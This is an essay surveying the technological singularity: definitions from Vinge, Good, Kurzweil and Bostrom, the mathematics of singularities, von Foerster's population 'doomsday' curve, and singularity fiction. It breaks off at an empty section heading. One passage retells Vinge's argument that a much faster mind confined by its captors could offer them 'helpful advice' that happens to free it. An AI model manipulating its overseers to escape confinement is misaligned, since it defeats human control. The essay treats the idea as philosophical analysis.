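# The technological singularity as a limit on prediction, and the criticism of writing about it

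## The argument and the terms it uses

The technological singularity is a hypothetical turning point in history that technology would bring about. A 1993 essay by Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, popularized the use of the term for the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. This intelligence might be a computer program, a network of computers or a technologically enhanced human brain. Many writers expect it to lead quickly to superintelligence, a mind that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every intellectual task. They often add that people living before the singularity cannot foresee the world after it.

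This added claim of unpredictability has stronger and weaker forms. The strongest is that people can know nothing useful in advance about the world after superintelligence. TV Tropes' *The Singularity*, a page on a website that catalogues the conventions of fiction, calls predictions of life after a singularity "by definition impossible". The Singularity Summit's organisers more cautiously described an "event horizon" beyond which present models of the future "may cease to give reliable answers", in a text for the yearly conference that IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, reprinted in 2009. The futurist David Wood, in Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, includes in his definition outcomes that are "practically impossible to foresee".

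Some people draw a conclusion from this about futurist writing. If the world after the singularity lies beyond prediction, there seems little point in reading anybody's guesses about it. Call this the argument from definition:

1. The singularity is the point beyond which nobody can predict anything.
2. Nobody can say anything informative about what nobody can predict.
3. Therefore speculation about what follows the singularity is uninteresting.

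The argument has more going for it than its brevity suggests. It opens with a definition, and no discovery about computers or brains can refute a definition. The premise about informative statements has ordinary experience behind it. Suppose a lottery draws one ball from a hundred. Someone could write ten pages on the prospects of ball 41, and a reader would finish them knowing exactly as much about the draw as before. Nor does the argument depend on superintelligence being impossible or far off. A person can grant the futurists their machines and their dates and still regard their books about the aftermath as a waste of paper. (The conclusion does lean on an unstated assumption, that speculation which informs nobody cannot be interesting for some other reason.)

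In *A World of Views*, Veitas and Weinbaum (2014) come close to the same conclusion with a milder argument. They admit that they do not know whether a singularity will happen or what it would be like. They call the situation on its brink "more important and informative than any speculation about the Singularity itself", and they study the social and technical changes that seem to lead there. They are judging where effort is most useful, so speculation about the singularity might still have some value.

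### Three meanings of "singularity"

Writers have used "singularity" to mean different things. *The Singularity is Nonsense*, Tim Tyler's essay against the term, quotes a passage in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom separates three of these meanings. The first, "Verticality", is a time when technological development becomes extremely fast. The second, "Superintelligence", is the creation of superhuman artificial intelligence. The third, "Unpredictability", is a time beyond which people can predict nothing, except perhaps what they can deduce directly from physics. Bostrom thought unpredictability was an unfortunate choice for a definition.

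Any of these could happen without the others. Engineers might learn to build cheap factories that copy themselves, so that the number of factories doubles every month. Technology would then transform the world very quickly, but humans would still do all the designing, and people could use simple arithmetic to predict roughly how many factories there would be months later. Or a laboratory might build a superintelligence that needs a power station to run and has to wait years for the results of its experiments, as everybody else does. Development elsewhere would continue at about the same pace as before. If the machine only proved theorems for its owners, outsiders could predict much about its effects.

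In an 1873 essay, which Transpolitica quotes, the physicist James Clerk Maxwell wrote of "singular points" at which an influence too small to notice decides a great outcome, as when a spark kindles a forest or a word starts a war. The future of a world at such a point could be very hard to predict, even if its minds were ordinary and its technology slow.

Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy, Part I*, argues that all careful accounts of a singularity by the middle of this century combine acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. He also describes the position of the physicist Eric Chaisson, who accepts accelerating change and the coming of superintelligence but not the discontinuity, because he sees no reason to think this step more important than earlier increases in complexity.

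Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, sorts the field into conflicting schools, according to a summary on LessWrong, an online forum. The futurist Ray Kurzweil projects present trends to work out what engineers will be able to build, and dates the singularity to 2045. Vinge holds that a predictor must be at least as smart as whatever it predicts, so humans cannot imagine progress after the singularity. The statistician I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion, in which machines able to design better machines improve themselves repeatedly. A reader who takes the date from Kurzweil and the unpredictability from Vinge is combining conflicting views, since Kurzweil's whole method is prediction.

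This confusion has led some people to stop using the word. According to AISafety.info, an educational project, people who work on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend) no longer use it much. In *Past developments and present capabilities*, the opening chapter of his book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom dismisses the "miscellaneous notions" that people group under the name. The argument from definition works only if the word means unpredictability. Evidence that computers are improving quickly, or even that a superintelligence exists, does not show that prediction has failed without a further argument connecting the two.

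### What a singularity is in mathematics

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function has no well-defined value. The curve x = 1/(10 − t) has one at t = 10, where the formula divides by zero. The curve is shown here beside an exponential one that starts at the same value, 0.1, and doubles with every unit of t.

| t | x = 1/(10 − t) | x = 0.1 × 2^t |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 3.2 |
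| 9 | 1 | 51.2 |
| 9.9 | 10 | 95.5 |
| 9.99 | 100 | 101.7 |
| 9.999 | 1,000 | 102.3 |
| 10 | undefined | 102.4 |
| 11 | −1 | 204.8 |

The exponential curve is the higher of the two for almost all of the time before t = 10, but it has a finite value at every date, and no date on it is special. The other curve, the hyperbola 1/(10 − t), stays low for most of that time and then grows past any given number before t reaches 10. An exponential quantity always takes the same time to double, whereas the hyperbola doubles whenever the remaining time halves. Its first doubling takes 5 units, the next 2.5 and the next 1.25, so infinitely many doublings fit into ten units of time. An exponential quantity grows at a rate proportional to its size (dx/dt = ax), while this hyperbola grows at a rate equal to the square of its size (dx/dt = x²).

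A person who expects only exponential growth is therefore not expecting a singularity in the mathematical sense. This is the computer scientist Toby Walsh's first quibble with the term in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), and Tyler thinks it is reason enough to drop the word. Some modellers take the mathematics literally. In *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020), a "weak" singularity occurs when machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence, and a "strong" one occurs when the modelled quantity goes to infinity. The strong definition is convenient because it does not require agreement on how much intelligence is enough for a singularity.

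A famous hyperbola of this kind reached its date on 13 November 2026. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. They supposed that human beings, unlike fruit flies in a milk bottle, communicate and cooperate, so that a larger population grows faster per head. The curve that fitted best was

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

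where N is the number of people and t the year. It goes to infinity in late 2026, with a margin of error of five and a half years either way. The exact day was a joke: it was von Foerster's birthday, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explained to Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*.

When the day came, more than eight billion people were alive. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the equation had given fairly accurate projections until about 1993. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, shows how growth departed from the equation by plotting one divided by the population, which turns a hyperbola into a straight line that falls to zero at the singular date. The data from about 1800 to 2000 lie close to a line that would reach zero in 2030, but after 2000 they bend away from zero. Cohen's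 explanation is that people chose to have fewer children, which von Foerster had not allowed for.

The breakdown was therefore a property of the formula. A demographer in 1960 could infer from the division by zero that the formula would have to fail by about 2026, but not what population would do instead. Describing population in 2027 just requires a different model. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) quotes Koppl and colleagues' general statement that a singularity marks "the point at which our model no longer applies".

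Hut (2017), in *Singularities as Hints, Unrelated to Reality*, recalls the first model of the atom with a nucleus, in which electrons circled like planets. Calculations showed that the electrons would radiate away their energy and crash into the nucleus in far less than a second, where the distance would be zero and the attraction infinite. Physicists took this as a sign that the model was wrong, and over several decades they developed quantum theory, which describes atoms without the infinity. Hut, an astrophysicist, thinks that talk of a technological singularity makes the mistake of believing the infinity. However, his example is the exponential growth of computing, which stays finite at any finite time. The comparison therefore suits a forecast like von Foerster's better than one like Kurzweil's, though Hut's warning against extending a trend past its range applies to both.

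### The singularity and the event horizon of a black hole

Eden traces the futurists' use of "singularity" to black holes rather than to mathematics. Vinge early on compared the singularity to the centre of a black hole, while the Summit organisers spoke of the event horizon. Tyler complains, fairly, that people who define the term cannot decide which of the two they mean.

A black hole is a region from which nothing can escape, not even light. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009) describes the event horizon as the boundary of that region, the surface formed by the points of no return. For a black hole with the mass of the sun, the horizon would lie about three kilometres from the centre. The singularity is inside the horizon. According to general relativity (Einstein's theory of gravity), the structure of space and time breaks down there, so strictly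 speaking the singularity has no location. Many physicists regard the singularity as evidence that the theory has reached its limit, much as they regarded the earlier prediction that atoms would collapse. Others are willing to accept singularities as real features of the universe.

At the event horizon, by contrast, the theory works. Physicists can calculate that a traveller who falls through notices nothing unusual as she crosses, and that afterwards she cannot avoid moving inward. The horizon blocks signals from inside, and a colleague at a safe distance would see her watch tick more and more slowly but would never see her cross.

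The two metaphors therefore support different claims. If superintelligence resembles a singularity, present theories of society fail when it arrives, but a better theory might succeed. If it resembles an event horizon, people living before its arrival can get no information from after it. That is true of any future date, however, and people still make forecasts. The comparisons only illustrate what a limit on knowledge might be like and are not evidence about the future.

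The idea can be stated without the astrophysics as a prediction horizon, the time beyond which a given observer's forecasts are no better than guesses. The horizon varies with the observer and the question. Tyler points out that some things are unpredictable over a few seconds, while others are highly predictable over billions of years.

### Prediction, speculation and scenarios

To predict is to assign unequal probabilities to the things that might happen. A forecaster who gives rain a 70 per cent chance is predicting, as is a voter who says only that one of three candidates is less likely to win than the others. Nobody has grounds to predict a lottery draw, because every ball is equally likely. To speculate is to explore what might be, with or without assigning probabilities. A scenario is a possible future worked out with its causes and consequences. Its maker does not claim that it will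 happen, but wants to see what would follow if it did, or to prepare for it.

The population paper shows how easily readers confuse predictions with scenarios. It failed as a prediction. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, replies that von Foerster never believed in his doomsday and expected social, biological or ecological limits to keep the population in bounds. The population paper mostly supports Rocha's reading. Its subtitle includes the condition "if it grows as it has grown", and von Foerster and colleagues end by discussing a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism for holding population steady, which in 1960 meant reducing the average family to a little above two children. They also wrote, deadpan, that they could predict doomsday to within about ten years, so they are partly responsible for the confusion. As a scenario, the paper describes a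 future that people might act to prevent, and its value does not depend on the date being right.

The argument from definition moves from a claim about prediction to a claim about speculation. It connects the two with the premise that nobody can say anything informative about the unpredictable, so that premise must hold for scenarios as well as forecasts.

"Unpredictable" is also ambiguous. A future is unpredictable in detail when nobody can say exactly which events will occur, and unpredictable in every respect when nobody can do better than guess on any question about it. Something can be unpredictable in detail but predictable in other respects. No one can track every molecule of air in a tyre, but any mechanic can predict the pressure. Wood, in the Transpolitica survey, gives the example of a terrorist who wires a nuclear bomb to a trigger that depends on radioactive decay. Nobody can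 say when the bomb will explode, but the result will predictably be devastating.

Superintelligence could be unpredictable in detail without being unpredictable in every respect. Yampolskiy (2019) takes this position in *Unpredictability of AI*, arguing that people cannot precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a system smarter than they are, but that statistical forecasts could still beat chance. The stronger claim, that superintelligence would be unpredictable in every respect, is much easier to refute because a single well-founded prediction is enough, and Bostrom's wording for Unpredictability already allows for predictions that follow from physics. But the argument from definition depends on something close to that stronger claim. If only the details are unpredictable, its second premise counts against speculation about the details and leaves the broad outlines open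 to discussion.

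## From von Neumann's remark to Vinge's essay, 1958 to 1993

The earliest remark that Vinge cites in his history of the singularity is about human affairs rather than prediction. John von Neumann, a mathematician who helped found game theory and modern computing, died in February 1957, and his friend Stanislaw Ulam wrote an obituary for the American Mathematical Society. *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958) recalls a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and changes in how people live, which seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity" in history beyond which "human affairs, as we know them, could not continue".

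Ulam reports the remark in a single sentence and does not say when the conversation took place or which of the two men brought up the word "singularity". Just before it, he quotes von Neumann's worry that people might one day stop caring about abstract science, so the subject seems to be whether a familiar way of life, including mathematics, would last. The letters of Oppenheimer and Ulam (1958) add little. In December 1957 Ulam sent the physicist Robert Oppenheimer a hasty first draft and asked what to leave out or add. The draft already had the remark in its final wording, and Oppenheimer replied that he would not change a word.

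"Essential singularity" is a technical term, and a mathematician could read more into it than Ulam did. The function e^(1/x) has one at zero. At x = 0.1 its value is about 22,000 and at x = 0.01 it has 44 digits, but at x = −0.1 it is only 0.000045. If x can be a complex number, the function comes as close as one likes to every possible value within any distance of zero, however small. Ulam did not conclude that anything could happen near such a point in history, though someone who took the adjective seriously might. On the next page he described von Neumann's forecasts as "a sort of analytic continuation", the technique by which mathematicians extend a function beyond the region where they first defined it, but he did not connect these forecasts with the singularity. Most of von Neumann's guesses about the Second World War came true, but the calamity he expected soon after it did not.

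Von Neumann himself came nearer to a claim about the limits of knowledge two years before he died. *Can We Survive Technology* (von Neumann, 1955) described a crisis caused by the size of the earth. He argued that human reactions and habits fix the pace of most activities, so faster technology had mainly let people act over larger areas in the same time, and now they were running out of room. He thought the crisis would probably grow far worse by 1980, and wrote that "nobody can say" when or how it would end, or what would follow. Yet he still considered the next 25 years worth studying. He said at the start that the subject called for some speculation, and he made forecasts about energy, including that nuclear reactors would become much more economical.

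### Good's intelligence explosion

Whereas von Neumann's crisis came from people using powerful technology on a small planet, I. J. Good's came from machines that would take over the designing. In a research report for IBM, Good (1959) supposed that somebody builds a good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, and puts it to work designing a better one. An "explosion" would follow, in which people handed all the problems of science and technology to machines. He thought that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was close to a critical size, so he expected the world to pass quickly, with little warning, from having no very good machine to having a great many.

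The best-known version is in Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Its steps are:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human being, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.
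5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

The weak point in Good's argument is the move from step 3 to step 4, because a machine that can improve on its own design need not start an explosion. If each generation's improvement is half the size of the one before, the improvements continue forever, but their total never exceeds twice the first. Good's argument requires the gains to stay large, and steps 1 to 3 don't guarantee that.

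Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, which would leave people with devices that were "merely fantastically useful" for finding information, translating, and writing uninspired music and poetry. He thought there was probably no such ceiling. In a note, he suggested that a brain with too many neurons might be impossible to organise, like a business that has grown too large.

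Good was willing to predict what would happen after the explosion. In the 1962 essay he predicted overpopulation, because medicine would eliminate disease, and unemployment, because robots would be efficient. He wanted a single machine under the control of the United Nations. If America and Russia each built one, he supposed the two machines would meet at a summit conference and decide to join together. His guess for the date was 1978. In the 1959 report he had named the two extreme outcomes, utopia and the extermination of the human race, and said that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

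The 1965 paper contains two short remarks on what people cannot know. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to use vast artificial neural circuits, which now looks like a good guess, but later machines would be designed by other machines, and "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" He was vaguer about society, which he said the explosion would transform "in an unimaginable way", according to an extract in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*. Neither remark is an argument, though the first suggests one. People can partly foresee what human engineers will build because they share the engineers' ideas, but they can't do this with engineers whose ideas are beyond them.

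Good's paragraph on the intelligence explosion, reprinted in full in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, ends with a complaint that people so seldom made the point outside science fiction. He added, "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously." Within a few years, a science fiction writer had encountered the difficulty while writing fiction.

### Campbell's rejection letter

In 1966 the magazine *Analog* published "Bookworm, Run!", an early story by Vinge about a chimpanzee with surgically enhanced intelligence and a radio link to an enormous database. The obvious sequel would have been about the first human to receive the same treatment. Vinge never wrote it, but he tried something similar, and *Analog*'s editor, John W. Campbell, rejected it. *Vinge's Law*, a web page on writing clever characters, reproduces a passage in which Vinge says Campbell's letter began, "Sorry—you can't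 write this story. Neither can anyone else."

Vinge first took this as a lesson in craft. He advised writers to keep superhuman characters offstage, or to show them as children or in disguise, as Campbell had done in one of his own stories. But he also came to see in it a general fact about the future. He had extended a trend in technology in the most straightforward way and found himself "precipitated over an abyss".

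Classics of Science Fiction's *If We Can't Imagine Human Superintelligence, Can We Describe It in Fiction* (2025) calls Campbell's reasoning silly. It argues that Campbell published stories about space travel long before NASA existed, and about atomic bombs before 1945, so an author shouldn't have to know what superintelligence is like in order to describe it. These examples don't carry over to minds, because a rocket in a story doesn't have to fly, but a brilliant remark has to be brilliant or the reader will notice, and the author has to think of it. The same is true of a plan or a proof that appears on the page.

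Campbell's rule forbids showing a superhuman mind at work from the inside, but an author can still describe the world around it. A biographer who could not have discovered a law of physics can still describe Newton's habits and quarrels, and how his discoveries affected other people. Similarly, a futurist who asks what will happen to wages or governments does not need to portray that mind's thinking.

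### The 1983 column

Vinge said in a 2001 interview with the magazine *Locus* that the term "technological singularity" came to him on a scientific panel in 1982. He thought that if people ever created an intelligence equal to their own, things would very soon be very different, and the result would be "in some sense unknowable" because the creative impetus would no longer come from human beings. This extends Good's remark about the machines' principles to progress as a whole. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity* quotes the interview and the short column that Vinge then wrote for the January 1983 issue of *Omni*, a popular science magazine. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, on his website, Vinge calls the column his "first in-print fling at the Singularity".

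In the column he predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own. History would then reach a transition as impenetrable as "the knotted space-time at the center of a black ...", and the world would "pass far beyond our understanding". In 25 years the subject had changed from what could continue to what anyone could understand. In the *Locus* interview Vinge took von Neumann to have meant that progress would make the situation unknowable. He said that his own idea differed in the cause, which was the creation of something smarter than human. Ulam's sentence supports the point about the cause, but Vinge added the unknowability.

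The column's evidence comes from Vinge's own trade, science fiction. He reported that the singularity already troubled a number of writers and made it impossible to extrapolate realistically to an interstellar future. A writer who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead needed "a nuclear war in between", so that the world would still be intelligible. The war helps only by delaying the superhuman minds, and until they arrive a writer can describe the twenty-second century in as much detail as she likes. For Vinge, then, the obstacle was the arrival of smarter minds, whenever it came, and distance in time mattered only because it made their arrival more likely.

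Vinge later told Strange Horizons, a magazine of speculative fiction, that people who thought about technical progress in the late twentieth century mostly came to the idea independently. He said that in hard science fiction, which tries to respect known science, one could often see where an author had added a device to keep the background intelligible. His own novels came to rely on such devices.

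### The 1993 essay

In March 1993 Vinge spoke at a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center had helped to sponsor, and the essay he wrote for it became the standard statement of the idea. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, named four ways in which science might produce greater-than-human intelligence:

- Engineers might build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
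- Large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as a superhuman entity.
- The connection between people and computers might become so close that the users count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect itself.

Vinge thought that enhancing people was probably easier than building minds from nothing, since evolution had already solved the hardest problems. The choice of method also affects what anyone can know about a superintelligence, because one that began as a person with a better memory would start with human desires and a human past, while an artificial mind might not. Vinge had hoped that enhancing people would turn out to be clearly safer, but he gave up that hope because a mind built from scratch might be kinder than one descended from predators.

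Vinge predicted in the essay's abstract that the technological means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had already been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge added that he would be surprised if the event happened before 2005 or after 2030. That window has four years left. He based his prediction on the steady improvement of computer hardware, but he acknowledged that it could fail if single neurons do far more computing than most researchers thought. The machines of 1992 might then fall short of the brain by a factor of ten billion. In that case, hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s because people would be unable to automate its design, and machines would never reach superhuman intelligence.

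Vinge expected to be able to forecast much of the approach to the singularity in the ordinary way, with a trend, a range of dates and a sign that would show the forecast had failed. He predicted that automation would take over increasingly high-level jobs and that the final breakthrough would probably surprise even the researchers who made it. Prediction becomes difficult once greater-than-human intelligence drives progress. Vinge argued that progress would then speed up and would include the creation of still more intelligent entities "on a still-shorter time scale". He called this an exponential runaway, though exponential growth has a constant doubling time, and if each generation took half as long to create as the one before, the intervals would shrink like the doubling times in hyperbolic growth.

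Vinge called the singularity "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He wrote that he had "only analogies to point to" for what would happen a month or two afterwards, and he chose the rise of humankind.

Vinge also returned to the science fiction writers, who felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to set their most extravagant inventions millions of years ahead, but now careful extrapolation led them to something unknowable in the near future. Even interplanetary empires now seemed to belong to a time after humanity, as galactic ones once had. This is convincing as testimony about novelists. But novelists need characters whom readers can follow through a book, and someone who wants to know whether people will survive, or who will own the machines, does not. The writers could have hit the wall because of what a story requires, even if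 much about the future were predictable.

The black hole no longer appears in either the NASA text or the slightly shorter version, Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (1993), though both list the *Omni* column among their sources. Neither version mentions an event horizon, so the essay does not support attributing that comparison to Vinge. At one point in the longer version, he compares the singularity to a shock wave in a gas. The gas changes abruptly at a shock, but engineers can calculate its state on the far side from its state on the near side, so the image suits a sudden change much better than an unknowable one.

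### Weak and strong superhumanity

Vinge drew his main distinction between kinds of superhuman mind while arguing that nobody could keep one locked up. He asked the reader to imagine being confined at home by captors who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner could surely devise "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. Five years of the prisoner's thought would take less than three minutes on the captors' clock. Vinge called a mind that is human in quality but much faster "weak superhumanity."

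Strong superhumanity is a difference in quality. Vinge admitted that it was hard to say precisely what it would be like, but he offered a thought experiment. He asked whether a dog's mind, sped up enormously, would gain any human insight from a thousand years of "doggy living". Presumably it would not. If a strongly superhuman mind is to people as people are to dogs, no amount of time would let people work out what it knows.

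The distinction also explains part of the trouble with Campbell's story. According to *Vinge's Law*, the novelist Larry Niven observed that an author can spend months on a puzzle and let the character solve it in seconds. An author can imitate a merely faster mind fairly well this way, but has no equivalent method for a mind that is qualitatively better.

In the NASA version, Vinge adds in brackets that if somebody cleverly rewired the dog's mind and then ran it at high speed, "we might see something different". The shorter version unfortunately leaves this out. The aside weakens the example, because the dog is held back by how its brain is organised, and a designer could change that. People could perhaps follow a superintelligence by improving themselves through the enhancement routes in Vinge's own list. In that case the limit would apply only to human minds as they are now.

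Vinge complained that most speculation about superintelligence assumed the weak kind, and argued that "our best guesses about the post-Singularity world" would come from thinking about the strong kind. He offered his own guesses in the last part of the essay. He thought strongly superhuman minds would probably communicate at widely varying speeds, often far faster than speech or writing. They might copy and merge parts of themselves, or grow and shrink to suit a problem. Minds of about human ability might survive as components of larger systems, some so single-mindedly devoted to a task that people today would put them in a mental hospital. He also thought humans might become physically extinct.

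Vinge reasoned about immortality with some care. A mind that never grows cannot live for ever, because after a few thousand years it would resemble a repeating tape. An immortal mind must therefore grow, but once it has grown enough, it may feel little kinship with the person it used to be. People of ordinary intelligence can follow this argument and look for flaws in it. The speculation is informative, although Vinge is the writer most often associated with the claim that such speculation is impossible. He evidently meant something weaker by "unknowable" than the argument from definition requires, and he later said so more explicitly.

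### What the comparison with animals supports

Vinge's 1993 essay relies mainly on a comparison with animals. Animals adapt, Vinge argued, but often no faster than natural selection. Humans can model the world in their heads and ask "what if?", so they can solve many problems thousands of times faster. Because machines would run such simulations much faster still, he argued, the coming age would differ from the human past as much as humans differ from "the lower animals".

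This is a reasonable argument that the change would be large. One advance in thinking remade the planet within a short time by evolutionary standards, so another might do the same. The argument gives much less support to the claim that people could never comprehend the future that followed. That claim requires minds that are better in kind, but Vinge describes only a gain in speed here, and his example of the dog shows that speed alone does not produce a new kind of understanding. Enough speed might plausibly lead to better kinds of minds, since fast designers could find new designs, but Vinge does not argue for this extra step.

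In an afterword to "Bookworm, Run!" Vinge wrote that a bright fellow like Mark Twain could predict television, whereas a dog never could. A dog can't make even a bad forecast of television, because it has no language in which to state one and no notion of a century. Human beings can write down hypotheses about minds cleverer than their own and find mistakes in each other's reasoning about them. The step from dog to human may have been the step from having no general theories to having some, which could happen only once, or there may be further steps of the same size above us. In making the comparison, Vinge simply assumed that there are further steps and that we are in the dog's position, not Twain's, in relation to what is coming.

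Classics of Science Fiction responds to the analogy by citing research on animal senses. It argues that people cannot imagine being a dog but can study how a dog perceives the world. This is true, but it shows only that a cleverer creature can learn about a simpler one from the outside. The optimist needs an example of a simpler creature learning about a cleverer one, such as a dog learning about people.

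A dog knows that the sound of a tin being opened means food and that a suitcase in the hall means trouble. It has no idea what a salary or an airport is, yet it predicts parts of its owner's behaviour much better than chance. So even if superhuman minds were to people exactly what people are to dogs, the future would be unpredictable in many of the ways that matter most, but not in every respect. Dogs also had no part in designing people, whereas people will design at least the first superhuman minds or become them. Vinge himself stressed that "we are the initiators", with some freedom to set the starting conditions, and Good had made the same assumption when he wanted to give the machines the aim of serving people. Knowing what aim a mind was built to have would give people evidence about its behaviour that no dog has ever had about its owner, but only if the builders succeed and the aim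 survives the redesigns.

The analogy works best as a warning about confidence. The dog does not know that it lacks the idea of a salary. If humans lacked some equally important idea, they would not notice either, and their predictions about superintelligence would seem as complete to them as they do now. Nobody can rule this out by examining their own thoughts. This possibility is a reason to doubt a forecast and leave room for surprises, but it does not show that every forecast is worthless.

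## Novels and stories about the singularity, 1986 to 2012

Vinge went on publishing novels for decades after Campbell told him that nobody could write about a superhuman mind. In *Vernor Vinge*, a 2003 interview, he told Blaschke that he liked both hard science fiction and stories on the grandest scale, but that the two now conflicted. He found it sad that interstellar empires had come to seem post-human, "since the present-day audience and I are not post-human." He called the idea "a powerful constraint" on his fiction, though other writers found ways to work within it that he had not used.

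### Writing around the event

The oldest way for an author to avoid portraying a superior mind is to have the character die. Chiang, in *Ted Chiang on Superintelligence and Its Discontents*, traces the habit to J. D. Beresford's *The Hampdenshire Wonder* (1911), usually considered the first novel about superhuman intelligence, in which a child genius dies before he can do much. In Olaf Stapledon's *Odd John* (1935), a colony of superhumans choose to die rather than fight the rest of the world. This method works for one prodigy or a small colony, but it would hardly work for a civilisation of machines.

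In *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), Vinge's characters miss the singularity. They travel into the far future inside stasis fields, bubbles in which time stops, and come out to find the Earth empty. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Vinge, Vernor* compares it to an abandoned playground. The characters have to solve a murder and explain humanity's disappearance. The American Interest's *Humanity 2.0* (2007) states flatly that the missing people fled to "unknown transcendent realms", but Vinge only implies this, and some of his characters believe that aliens wiped everybody out. One of the last people to enter stasis can describe the extraordinary engineering of the final years, but he also missed the end.

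The writer Bruce Sterling thought that fellow writers were abusing this kind of gap. In a 2004 talk, which artlung's *Science Fiction Definition via Bruce Sterling* transcribes in part, he accused them of using the singularity as a source of "plot coupons". It rips everything apart and leaves behind pieces of itself that can bend the plot in any direction, like the gods at Troy. The complaint is serious because if nobody can say what a singularity does, an author can blame it for anything. Vinge's *Marooned in Realtime* mostly avoids this problem, because it takes a single fact from its singularity, that the people are gone, and gives the rest of the plot ordinary human causes.

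In *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), Vinge changed the laws of physics instead. His galaxy has four concentric zones. Intelligence is impossible in the Unthinking Depths at the core. The Slow Zone around them contains Earth and allows only limited machine intelligence. In the Beyond, machines can be superhuman and ships can travel faster than light. The Transcend, at the outer edge, allows minds that are nearly godlike. Vinge told *Prometheus*, a libertarian science fiction newsletter, in 1999 that a superhuman being entering the Slow Zone would have to die, suspend operations or become dumber. The zones let him set how much intelligence was possible in each place to suit a plot.

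One of the godlike minds does appear in the story. It wakes after five billion years and begins absorbing civilisations by the million, and the reader follows it mostly through where it has been and what it has destroyed. The prequel, *A Deepness in the Sky* (1999), stays in the Slow Zone. There Vinge worked out in detail what would happen if the future he thought he could not describe never came, and the result was a forecast of sorts. He told Prometheus that the book shows about as good a future as people could expect if computer hardware stopped improving, with civilisations that rise, over-optimise and collapse for thousands of years.

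### Writing from below

Chiang (2000) wrote a one-page story for the scientific journal *Nature* in the form of an editorial from a future journal. Its title was "Catching Crumbs from the Table". According to Black Gate's *Birthday Reviews*, he retitled it "The Evolution of Human Science" when he collected it in 2002. In the story, no human has submitted original research for 25 years. "Metahumans", whose parents chose a gene therapy for them before their brains began to form, make all the discoveries and share them through a neural link that ordinary brains cannot use. The journals print translations, which puzzle even the most brilliant human readers.

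Human scientists have therefore taken up interpretation. Some decipher the translated papers. Others take metahuman devices apart to learn what physical principles they use. Researchers in the most speculative branch observe metahuman laboratories from a distance, including a collider under the Gobi Desert that gives off a strange pattern of neutrinos. The portable neutrino detector is also a metahuman device, and humans don't know how it works.

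Chiang writes about what happens to ordinary humans and does not describe a single metahuman idea. Parents of a metahuman child must either let it join its own culture and watch it become incomprehensible to them, or keep it from that culture, which is a terrible deprivation for the child. So almost no one chooses the therapy any more. The editorial also answers critics who compare human science to Native Americans researching bronze when European steel is for sale. It replies that the comparison would be more apt if humans were competing with metahumans, but there is plenty for all. A reader can use this scenario without knowing what metahumans think about, by noticing that the cheerful answer depends on abundance and considering how much worse the same arrangement would be without it.

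The story also improves on the comparison between people and dogs. In its world, experiments have confirmed one scholar's reading of decade-old metahuman papers on genetics, so people can check results they could never have found. Many people are already in that position with the sciences, and 4gravitons' *Science as Hermeneutics* (2020), a physics blog post, calls Chiang's picture "oddly familiar".

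### Writing from inside

Chiang had tried something harder nine years earlier in "Understand" (1991), which is narrated in the present tense by a man whose intelligence is rising. Leon Greco, a designer, receives an experimental hormone to repair brain damage after an accident, and it also makes him far more intelligent. His early feats are easy to follow. He works out how light would reflect from a pair of gears for an advertisement while keeping up a dull conversation with friends, and he stays ahead of the CIA. These are human tasks done faster and better, a weak form of superhumanity that a patient author can imitate.

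Then Greco outgrows ordinary language and designs a better one. Chiang describes it as wonderfully compact but doesn't print a sentence of it, and he couldn't have. Greco later reports having insights into his own mind without saying what they are, so the story is told from inside a superior mind but leaves out its best thoughts.

The story does fully convey a quarrel about aims. Greco meets Reynolds, another patient of similar ability, who wants to save the world. Greco wants only to understand things and enjoy their beauty, and each finds the other in his way. Reynolds wins by speaking one word, which sets off a chain of memories that he has planted in Greco's mind. Readers could not construct that weapon, but they can see that two equally clever minds may want different things, and that their cleverness makes the disagreement more dangerous.

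In his 2025 reply to Campbell on Classics of Science Fiction, James Wallace Harris argues that writers regularly describe what they have not experienced. This argument is strongest for characters like the early Greco. Harris cites *Flowers for Algernon*, in which an operation turns a man with a learning disability into a scholar who picks up languages quickly, and *Beggars in Spain*, whose engineered people sleep less and so have more time to learn and compete. He thinks an author need only imagine slight enhancements and work out their impact. This is good advice, but in giving it Harris concedes most of Campbell's point. His examples stay close to abilities that some people have now, so they don't show whether anyone could write the later Greco from his point of view.

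### Writing straight through

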